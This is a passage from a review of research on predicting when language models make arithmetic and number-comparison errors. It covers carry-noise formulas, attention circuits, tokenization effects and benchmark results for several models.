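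With this tolerance, the share of correct digits rose from 86.26% to 89.56%. The method corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. With no tolerance it corrected 44%, but it also made so many correct digits wrong that the share of completely correct answers fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. The table compares the method with a simpler one, which uses a single probe to read the correct digit and overwrites the model's digit with it.

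| | Unaided | Single digit probe | Two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, digits | 86.3% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, whole answers | 28.1% | 30.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, digits | 72.9% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, whole answers | 31.7% | 37.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, digits | 93.3% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, whole answers | 56.3% | 64.4% | 57.1% |

The simpler method, which doesn't use a carry potential, does better on two of the three models. So the repairs show that the final vector often contains information about the right digit, but they don't show that this information takes the form the noise account describes.

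A further experiment helps to locate the fault. When the researchers gave the method the true carry and kept the probe for the column sum, 96.0% of Qwen3-4B's digits came out right. When they gave it the true column sum and kept the probe for the potential, only 90.5% did. The carry is evidently harder to recover than the column sum, as both the noise account and the lookahead rule predict.

The repairs are in some tension with the noise formula, though. In the formula, the model's estimate of the potential is wrong, and a probe that read this estimate would return the same wrong carry. The method can repair a digit only when the vector also holds a better estimate than the one the model used. Wen and colleagues conclude that models often keep a correct potential and fail when they convert it to a digit. That may be true of the 30% to 44% of errors that the method repairs, but then the noise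 enters during the conversion, while the formula puts it in the estimate. The method also reads the vector from which the model is about to write the digit, so it catches errors as they happen and can't identify risky sums beforehand.

### Does the formula work for multiplication?

Long multiplication ends in column additions with carries, so the same kind of noise might also cause multiplication errors. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-2B with all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. The best-fitting noise level, 0.13, gave an $R^2$ of −1.74.

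A negative $R^2$ means that the curve does worse than a flat line at the average error rate. Here, its squared error is 2.74 times that of the flat line. This can happen even with the best noise level because the formula can't produce a flat line. The curve always has peaks at the whole numbers, and lower noise only makes them narrower. The observed errors were spread over the whole range of potentials.

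One reason may be the size of the carries. In 99 × 99, the tens column receives two products of 81 and a carry of 8 from the units, which makes 170, so the next column has a potential of 17. In an addition with three operands, the potential never reaches 3. It would be surprising if a model estimated 17 as precisely as 1, so the noise might well grow with the potential. Bolton and colleagues fitted only the version with constant noise.

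The parity pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits, described earlier, is stronger evidence against a noisy carry than the poor fit is, because it means at most 7.3% of those digits can be off by one, whatever the noise level. A noisy carry remains plausible in the two highest columns, where most wrong digits were off by one.

For nearly every operand size, the models did best on multiplication problems without carries, such as 40 × 22, and worst when more than two columns carried, as in 99 × 55. This is weak support for any account of carries, because problems without carries also tend to have small digits.

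### Predicting accuracy from length alone

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) also connects errors to noise that crosses a threshold, but it leaves out carries. It predicts accuracy from problem length $c$ for tasks in which a model repeats a simple step many times.

They assume that, for a given task and prompt, a language model behaves like a small transformer whose settings differ slightly from those of one that never errs. Attention then picks up a little of every irrelevant token, and these small errors add up to an error vector. The model writes a wrong token when the vector's length exceeds a threshold. If the largest error vector in an answer has $q$ independent Gaussian components, each with a variance that grows as $c^2$, the chance of a completely correct answer is

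$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is its incomplete version. The product $rc^2$ is the average squared length of the error vector, measured against the square of the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli interpret $r$ as a noise rate and $q$ as the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong.

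For $q = 2$ the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.004$, close to the fitted value for two of the models Raju and Netrapalli tested on plain addition, the formula gives an accuracy of 92% for ten-digit numbers, 46% for twenty digits and 14% for forty. If each digit failed independently and accuracy at ten digits were the same, it would still be 84% at twenty digits and 71% at forty. They report that a formula with independent failures for each token fits their data poorly. Bie and colleagues, who count only the columns where a carry is a close call, found that independent failures largely fit their data.

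The tests covered eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all wrote out intermediate steps. The tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, decimal addition, decimal addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication by 7,869. The curve closely followed the measured accuracy in most cases, including multiplication for all three models.

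The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain decimal addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them, add each pair and pass on the carries. With this prompt, the formula fitted. That supports their suspicion, but they didn't check which methods the model had used before. The result also means the formula works for this model only when the prompt specifies the method.

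The good fits are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Raju and Netrapalli fitted $r$ and $q$ separately for each model and task (48 values for 24 curves) and judged each curve on the data used to fit it. A stricter test would estimate $r$ and $q$ from short problems and predict the accuracy on long ones. Letting the variance grow in proportion to $c$ instead of $c^2$ fitted equally well on average, so the data don't show whether the small errors reinforce each other as the derivation assumes. The interpretation of $q$ is also doubtful. On the chain of linear formulas, $q$ was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both models had the same possible answers.

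The paper's best evidence for the mechanism comes from a prompt that the mechanism suggested. If a model attends to the wrong digits, labeling each digit with its place should help. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the numbers as polynomials, with a power of $x$ marking each digit, and its accuracy on multiplication rose above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.004. The new prompt also made the model write out more steps, which could have improved accuracy for other reasons.

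The formula gives every sum of the same length the same chance of failure, so it can't be used to predict which operands are more likely to cause an error or what the wrong answer will be. In Raju and Netrapalli's conference slides, the example of a mistake is 9627541239 + 2928938366. The right answer ends in 605, but the model's ended in 065. A carry that is off by one can't explain why the hundreds digit was 0 instead of 6. It looks more as if the model swapped two digits while writing.

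## Do accounts of number comparison predict when models pick the wrong number?

Comparing two numbers involves no carries, so most of the accounts discussed so far don't apply to it directly. A question that offers two numbers also has only one wrong answer, so a useful account has to predict which pairs the model will get wrong.

### A greater-than circuit in GPT-2

The first detailed circuit for comparison came from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. For a start year ending in $Y$, they scored the model by the probability it gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the others:

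$$\sum_{y>Y} p_y - \sum_{y\le Y} p_y.$$

GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, and its top answer was always a valid year. The task therefore produced no wrong answers to explain.

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used a form of activation patching that changes what a component receives along one chosen route. They replaced the start year with one ending in 01. A component that normally favors years after 32 then favors years after 01, so the score drops if that component matters. They found the following steps, with layers numbered from 0:

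1. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the end of the sentence.
2. The MLP in layer 8 works on this information and passes its results mainly to later MLPs.
3. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. The MLP in layer 11 does the same for roughly the next 50 years.

When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. Swapping the two inputs lowered the score to −36.6%, meaning GPT-2 favored invalid years.

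The ten most important neurons in layer 10 add up to a rough version of greater-than, much like a small bag of heuristics, though no single neuron in the layer computes it. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire later studied the same task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using the method that Ameisen and colleagues used on Claude. They found an influential feature that promotes end years above 60 whatever the start year is, so it promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790. From this feature alone, we'd expect errors on wars that start late in a century. But GPT-2's top answers for those wars were also valid, so other components must compensate for the feature. A list of what individual components do can therefore suggest errors that the whole model doesn't make.

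### When the circuit is active on the wrong task

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts. The last column shows how much of GPT-2's performance remained when only the original circuit received the real number.

| Prompt | Should be | GPT-2 favors | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger | Larger | 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Larger | Larger | 88.9% |
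| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger | Larger | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Smaller | Larger | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Smaller | Larger | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Larger | YY itself | Not used |

For the list of numbers, adding one more MLP and two more heads brought the figure to 90.3%.

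The fourth and fifth rows are real errors, and the circuit explains them well. GPT-2 uses the same components as before, and they promote larger numbers even though the correct answer is a smaller one. But Hanna and colleagues report observing this while trying prompts, rather than predicting it from the circuit.

The account could have predicted some of these errors. The circuit copies a number and promotes larger ones, so if it is active on a task that needs a smaller number, the answer will be too large. But the account doesn't describe when the circuit is active. On the prompt in the last row, the circuit would have given the right answer, but GPT-2 used a different set of heads and MLPs and repeated the number. Someone who expected the circuit to be active on every prompt with this format would have predicted the errors on the two backward prompts but missed this one.

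The simpler rule that GPT-2 tends to count upwards predicts its errors on wars described from end to start just as well, and requires no knowledge of heads or MLPs. When Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 short lists of random four-digit numbers, where any continuation is acceptable, it mostly continued with a number larger than the last one. This tendency faded as the lists approached 20 numbers.

### Comparing on a line

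Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers, using prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model represents numbers on a curve, as in the helix account, but for this task it mainly uses their position along a straight line.

One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second. The residual stream there then contains the sum

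$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are curves that convert each number into a distance along its direction. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a single verdict. Twelve neurons do much of this work.

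The model encodes the result of a comparison as the position of the larger number rather than its value. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a question about 60 and 10 into one about 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations indicated that the first number was larger, so the model wrote the first number in the new question.

This account predicts the effects of interventions well, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't use it to predict natural errors. All their two-digit pairs differed by more than 10 and had different first digits, so their tests left out the pairs that should be hardest. If the model compares distances along two directions, it is more likely to get 52 and 51 wrong than 60 and 10. Because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are separate curves, a mismatch between them could also make the model fail on 52 and 51 but succeed when the order is reversed.

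They also found that with three numbers, the model marks the second and third according to whether each is the largest so far. They suggest it then reads these marks backwards from the last number. If so, a missed mark on the 90 in "70, 40 and 90" should make the model answer 70 rather than 40. The account would then predict which wrong answer the model gives as well as where the error occurs, but this depends on a final step they haven't worked out.

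The closeness of two numbers doesn't explain errors in every model. Levy and Geva examined Llama 3 8B's answers on pairs that differ in a single digit and concluded that closeness had no significant effect on how likely the model was to make a mistake. If the model encoded numbers along a straight line, we would expect more mistakes on closer pairs.

### Why 9.11 comes out larger than 9.8

The best-known comparison error is ranking 9.11 above 9.9 or 9.8. One explanation, given in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), is that models often receive 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", then compare the last tokens and pick 9.11 because 11 is larger than 9.

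This implies that a model with one token per digit shouldn't make the mistake. Qwen2.5-7B is such a model, yet in an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) it chose 9.11 over 9.8, writing that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The example shows that a model can treat the digits after the point as a whole number without having a token for 11, though not how often this happens.

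Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce instead attributed the error in Llama 3.1 8B to neurons associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.8 (September 11 follows September 8, and verse 11 follows verse 8). They found them with *Monitor*, a tool for exploring a model's neurons, and the model did better when they suppressed these neurons. This is causal evidence that the neurons contribute to the error, but the explanation is post hoc because the researchers started from a famous mistake and looked for neurons active on it.

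The idea that dates cause the error could be used to predict other errors. If it is right, the model should pick the wrong number when comparing 3.4 and 3.25, because March 25 is a date, but not when comparing 7.85 and 7.9, because July 85 isn't a date. A model that reads the digits after the point as a whole number should get both pairs wrong.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested these pairs and three others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though not to compare the two explanations. The results below are for a question-and-answer format.

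| Pair | Whole-number reading | Date reading | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Fails | Fails | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Fails | Fails | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Fails | No failure | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Fails | Fails | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Fails | Fails | Wrong |

The whole-number reading predicts errors on all five pairs, but only two produce errors. The date reading predicts errors on four, including those two. Neither explains why Llama compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly. Both errors involve a number ending in .11, so a rule that predicts errors whenever a number ends in .11 would match all five results, but we would be making it up after seeing them.

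Whether a model picks the wrong number depends on the prompt's format as well as the numbers. Sandoval found that Llama always compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in a question-and-answer format and correctly in a simpler one. An account based only on the numbers can't predict both results. When Sandoval copied the output of the layer-10 attention heads from the successful format into the failing one, the model answered correctly. Copying in the other direction caused the error. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11.

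Sandoval also tried to steer eight neurons that were unusually active in the failing format back to their values in the successful one, but this never corrected the answer. Sandoval chose the neurons by how active they were, not by whether they respond to dates or verses, so the experiment doesn't directly test the Transluce explanation.

Several problems make the study weak evidence. Sandoval writes in the text that the error and the repair occurred in 80% of the tested pairs, but the table shows the error in two of five pairs and the repair in one. The 1,000 runs behind each headline figure repeat the same question at a setting that should always give the same answer, so they don't test whether the result holds for other numbers. Sandoval also reports error rates such as 95% and 25% for models run only ten times, though ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. The claim that only even-numbered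 heads can fix the error needs an independent check, since the numbering of heads in a layer is largely arbitrary.

### Numbers that share digits

Marjieh and colleagues came closer to predicting errors in advance. In the similarity ratings described earlier, numerical size alone accounted for 61% of the variation across six models, digit edits alone for 21%, and both together for 73%. Telling a model to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of the digits but didn't remove it.

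They then designed questions on which this mixture should cause mistakes. In one, a user needs a chemical at a concentration of 785 parts per million and can choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. 791 is much closer to the target, but 685 shares two digits with it. They generated 6,474 such questions with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers, using a fixed recipe.

| Model | Wrong, three digits | Wrong, five digits |
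|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

This counts as predicting where errors occur, because the recipe came from the earlier finding and not from a list of mistakes. But the results don't show that shared digits caused the errors. A model that chose a test tube at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so Llama-3.1-8B's 47% error rate could come mostly from guessing. A fairer test would include control questions that offer, say, 679 instead of 685, since 679 is about as far from 785 but has no matching digit in the same place. If the error rate stayed the same, shared digits wouldn't be the cause.

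The similarity ratings also fail to predict which model makes more errors. GPT-4o chose the wrong test tube two or three times in about 13,000 answers, while Llama-3.1-70B was wrong more than a tenth of the time. The ratings would predict the opposite, since digit edits accounted for 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama's. Evidently, the likeness of two numbers' digits can affect a model's similarity ratings without affecting its choice of the larger or smaller number.

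### Centimeters and meters

Units create another conflict between how large a number looks and how large it is. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of their units, the true difference on a logarithmic scale is

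$$M = (\log_{10} r_1 - \log_{10} r_2) + (\log_{10} s_1 - \log_{10} s_2).$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is 1.96 and the unit part is −2, so $M$ is −0.04, which means 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when $M$ was far from zero and much less accurate when it was near zero.

Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear formulas to the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base on 20,000 comparisons of metric lengths and tested them on 5,000 others. The table shows the $R^2$ on the new comparisons. "Close" means the two lengths differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

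| Information in the formula | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True difference $M$ | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Number part and unit part of $M$ | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The best predictions come from a formula that uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger, which suggests that the model doesn't convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. In a close pair with different units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, because metric units differ by a factor of at least ten. The formula therefore treats all such pairs alike. If it gives more weight to the unit, for example, it ranks 1.2 m above both 110 cm, which is right, and 130 cm, which is wrong. Anyone could use such a formula to list the likely failures before running the model.

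This is a held-out test, and its result is among the better ones for predicting where errors occur. But $R^2$ measures how well the formula predicts the strength of the model's preference, not how many errors it finds. Pairs with the same unit probably also raise the score, since the larger number is the right answer in those pairs. Although Sasaki and colleagues showed by intervention that the model uses both cues internally, the formula requires only the question and a record of earlier answers.

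### Knowing the larger number and naming the other

Scientific notation causes even more trouble for small models. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked questions such as whether $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70% right, although a probe could recover the right answer from their activations at least 93% of the time.

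Probe results would have been poor predictors of which comparisons Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B got wrong. Both models chose the second number almost every time, whatever the values were, so the rule "it fails when the first number is larger" would locate nearly all their errors without a probe. Yuchi and colleagues used probes to read each number's size and compared the two readings. This comparison became unreliable only when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, suggesting that mistakes would occur mostly on close pairs.

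Across the seven models, those with more accurate probes in the first three layers also tended to answer more accurately. This helps predict which models will do better, but not which pairs of numbers a model will get wrong.

Larger models do much better. GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the mixed-notation questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini answered 92.1%. They made errors at all ratios, but especially when the numbers were close. Yuchi and colleagues report that the models were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation. This differs from Levy and Geva's results for Llama 3 8B, perhaps because the questions were worded differently. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.1 with much stronger models, so current models probably make fewer errors on mixed-notation pairs.

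## Do large deployed models fail where the accounts say they should?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't look for helices or carry signals inside them. But anyone can give these models sums and check whether they fail where the mechanisms found in small models predict they will.

*AI-rithmetic*, a paper by Bie and colleagues at Google, tested addition in Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers, both of that length, and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each model got 10,000 sums. The grading was lenient, since a reply containing several numbers counted as correct if any one of them was right.

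As numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that had to add without code, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. However, models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better because it usually ran a short Python script. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the script or from copying the result wrongly, and an account of how a model adds can't predict mistakes like these.

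### Close carries and shifted numbers

Most of the other mistakes were of two kinds. To find a close carry error, Bie and colleagues compare the model's answer with the correct one from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit. They then look at the total of the column to its right, which, unlike the column sum defined earlier, includes any carry into that column. If the digit is one too high and the total is 9, the model carried when the total was one short of the 10 needed. If the digit is one too low and the total is 10, the model failed to carry even though the total was just high enough.

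For example, in 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, so any two-digit answer starting with 2 is a close carry error. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 has no close carries, because its units total 18 and its tens total 19.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right by one or more places. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match such a shifted sum, with a shift of up to ten places in either direction, so an answer starting with 567900 would qualify. A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums about 0.002% of the time.

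Together, the two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also wrote answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, occasionally with thousands of digits.

The close carry definition is strict enough to make these shares informative. If a model's first wrong digit were random, it would meet the definition only about 2% of the time. A more demanding comparison is a model that misjudges carries equally often in every column. About 19% of its errors would be close carry errors, because about 19% of columns are close carries when the digits are random. Bie and colleagues sorted the first wrong digits by how far off they were and by the total of the next column,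 and the two close carry combinations were much more common than any other. Large models therefore have particular trouble when a column total is near the threshold.

### Which carry account do the errors fit?

A column can be a close carry in four ways. The table shows how often each occurs with random digits and whether it counts as risky under the lookahead rule, in which a model looks only one column ahead.

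| Column sum | Carry coming in? | Total | Share of columns | Lookahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 9 | 4.5% | Safe |
| 9 | No | 9 | 5% | Guess |
| 9 | Yes | 10 | 5% | Guess |
| 10 | No | 10 | 4.5% | Safe |

Every error that the lookahead rule allows is a close carry error, so the results from the large models are consistent with the rule. Baeumel and colleagues had published the rule a year earlier, based on much smaller models. But under the rule, nearly half of all close carries should not cause errors, and Bie and colleagues don't report how the errors divide among the four cases. If many errors came from column sums of 8 or 10, the rule would be wrong for these models.

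The errors fit Wen and colleagues' noisy carry signal equally well. In a sum of two numbers, a column is a close carry exactly when its carry potential is within 0.1 of the threshold of 1. With the noise level fitted to Qwen3-4B, about 98% of the carry errors should occur in these columns.

The two accounts differ on which close carries should fail. If a large model failed on 1% of them, the noise would have to be about 0.0024, a twentieth of the level in Qwen3-4B, and mistakes would occur only when the potential was within roughly 0.005 of 1. That happens mostly where a column sum of 9 has another close carry directly to its right. The noise account predicts that isolated close carries almost never fail and that neighboring ones fail fairly often. Under the lookahead rule, a column sum of 9 is equally likely to fail in both situations. Comparing these failure rates in the 10,000 answers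 from each model could settle the question, but nobody has published that comparison.

### A coin flip at every close carry

The one-parameter model of Bie and colleagues, mentioned at the start, is simpler because every close carry has the same error probability $p$. In it, a language model writing the answer from left to right fails at each close carry independently of the others, so it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 15$, this is about 86%.

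They tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they kept only the sums it answered correctly or got wrong through a close carry error, and chose $p$ to match its failure rate on these sums. Since this choice guarantees that the formula matches the failure rate, the test is whether it predicts where the first mistake occurs. If failures are independent, the chance of exactly $i$ correct close carries followed by a mistake is $p(1-p)^i$.

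The observed distributions were often close to this curve, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main exception was at the right-hand end, where several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula implies. Bie and colleagues connect this to models' generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. The lookahead rule suggests a more specific reason. The last close carry is in the units column about a fifth of the time, and looking one column ahead is enough there.

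This test is fairly weak, because any process that spreads mistakes evenly along the number would produce a similar curve. When $p$ is 1%, the first mistake should fall on the first close carry in 1.00% of sums and on the fifteenth in 0.87%, so the predicted curve is almost flat.

A stricter test would use the value of $p$ from sums with 15 close carries to predict accuracy on other sums. With $p = 1\%$, the formula gives 95% for 5 close carries and 74% for 30. Longer numbers contain more close carries, though, so the rule "longer sums fail more often" would predict a similar decline. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing sums of the same length. For 75-digit sums, the formula predicts 92% accuracy with 8 close carries and 82% with 20.

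Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula for independent failures, $(1-p)^n$, fit their data poorly, although two of their three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, were also tested in *AI-rithmetic*. Counting close carries instead of digits doesn't explain the difference in results. Close carries make up a nearly constant share of the columns in random sums, so accuracy would fall with length at almost the same rate under either count. A more likely reason is that Bie and colleagues removed misaligned, runaway and unexplained answers before fitting the formula, while Raju and Netrapalli counted every wrong answer. If so, the formula describes one kind of error reasonably well, but users would also need to know how often the other kinds occur.

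Even where the formula holds, it predicts little about a particular sum. For a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries, it narrows the first carry error to 15 possible positions and gives the direction of the error at each. But when $p = 1\%$, predicting a carry error at any one of those positions would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

### Why do the numbers slip sideways?

The carry accounts don't predict misalignment, because they assume that the model adds the right pair of digits in each column. So a forecast based on close carries would miss most of the mistakes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make. The helix, Fourier and heuristics accounts don't predict misalignment either, because researchers developed them mostly on single-token numbers, where there is nothing to misalign.

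Some of the work on small models could have suggested this error. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in Mistral-7B that track the operands' columns. If one of these heads tracked the wrong column in one of two 75-digit numbers, the model would add misaligned numbers. Raju and Netrapalli come closer to describing the error by assuming that models attend to irrelevant tokens, but their formula doesn't specify which ones.

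These models typically shift a number by one token, so the size of the shift in digits depends on how they split numbers into tokens. The two Gemini models and Gemma 3, which appear to use one token per digit, usually shift a number by one digit. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which use tokens of up to three digits, usually shift it by three.

GPT-5 is also noticeably more accurate when the operands' length is a multiple of three, which suggests that tokenization plays a part. A 75-digit number splits into 25 full three-digit tokens, while a 76-digit number has one digit left over at the end. Bie and colleagues used a Fourier transform to look for repeating patterns in how each model's misalignment rate varies with length. They found a clear pattern that repeats every three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models that take one digit at a time.

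Leftover digits can't fully explain the misalignment, because the models with one-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep track of digit positions if the tokens are all the same length.

### The fourth digit

OpenAI's earlier models had already shown how much tokens matter. Singh and Strouse, in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, after giving it eight worked examples. They wrote each sum with and without commas:

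| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As text | 8302080 | 3529456 | 11831536 |
| Tokens without commas | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| Tokens with commas | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

Commas force the model to group the digits from the right, so each token of the answer lines up with the tokens that produce it. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% without commas to 97.8% with them, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as spaces and dollar signs, worked about as well for GPT-3.5. Adding extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the improvement.

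In these first 90 sums, Singh and Strouse noticed that GPT-3.5 seemed to fail more often when the answer had more digits than either operand. To check this, they generated 1,300 new sums with controlled lengths. The table shows the results for sums written without commas, and some of the counts are calculated from percentages.

| | GPT-3.5 fails | GPT-3.5 succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer longer than both operands | 367 | 33 | 400 |
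| Answer no longer than the longer operand | 56 | 844 | 900 |

Flagging every sum with a longer answer finds 87% of the failures with 92% precision. The rule requires no knowledge of GPT-3.5's internals, and it predicted these failures in advance, since it came from the first set of sums and was tested on new ones. None of the carry accounts has predicted failures nearly this well on the models it describes.

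In 365 of GPT-3.5's 367 failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. (In the other two, it gave no valid answer or one of the wrong length.) The fourth digit of 11831536 comes from the third digits of the two operands. Those digits are at the end of the operands' first tokens, but the digit they produce is at the start of the answer's second token. So GPT-3.5 fails on the digit that has to move from one token to the next. The digit it writes instead is hard to predict, though off-by-one errors are slightly more common than others.

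Accuracy did not clearly depend on the number of carries, either in sums with commas or in sums without commas whose answers were no longer than the operands. This counts against the rule of flagging the sums with the most carries, but not against the lookahead rule or the noise account. Neither ties errors to the number of carries, since a sum can carry in every column without any column being a close call.

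The few remaining errors look like carry errors. With commas, GPT-3.5 missed 25 of the 1,300 sums, and in 24 of those the last digit of a token was off by one. Without commas, the same was true of 51 of the 56 failures in the second row of the table. A wrong carry from the next token would produce this error. Llama-3-8B makes the same error when a carry has to cross from one three-digit token to the next.

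### Predicting errors without the tokenizer

The comma experiment shows that we can't predict from the numbers alone whether GPT-3.5 will fail on 8302080 + 3529456. Adding commas changes neither the digits nor the carries, but the model should fail on one version and succeed on the other. An account based on columns and digits must also include token boundaries to predict such a model's errors.

Companies don't always publish how their models split numbers into tokens, and they change the method, so a forecast that was good for one version of a model could fail for the next. Singh and Strouse list Claude 2.1 among the models whose number tokens came from a general text-compression method, which might give 710 its own token but not 711. Bie and colleagues had to infer Claude Opus 4.1's scheme from token counts.

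Knowing the tokenizer isn't enough to predict which lengths are risky either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both group digits in threes from the left, but their risky lengths differ. The sum of two random numbers of the same length is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whether they have 75 digits or 76, so the rule for GPT-3.5 gives no reason to expect GPT-5 to do better on 75 digits. Singh and Strouse also found that the effect of grouping was just as strong in newer versions of GPT-3.5, weaker in GPT-4, and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. They suspect that larger models are better at compensating for badly aligned tokens.

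GPT-3.5 could also compensate by rewriting the problem first. When the examples in the prompt taught it to repeat the addition problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. So its failures also depend on what it writes before the answer.

### Newer models that reason first

*AI-rithmetic* is a limited test of the mechanisms. Bie and colleagues studied only the models' answers, even for Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. They defined the two kinds of error after inspecting mistakes, so the high shares describe errors already seen. They didn't use the definitions to predict failures on new sums. Their description of the set-up also omits how much hidden reasoning each model could do before answering. All the models tested have since been superseded.

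In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested newer models on October 31, 2026, to compare them with a system that adds using a small, fully checked network. Each model received 20 sums at each of five lengths, with reasoning set to high or the highest available level. The models had up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, and the description of the set-up does not mention tools. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 for five of the models.

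| Digits per number | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
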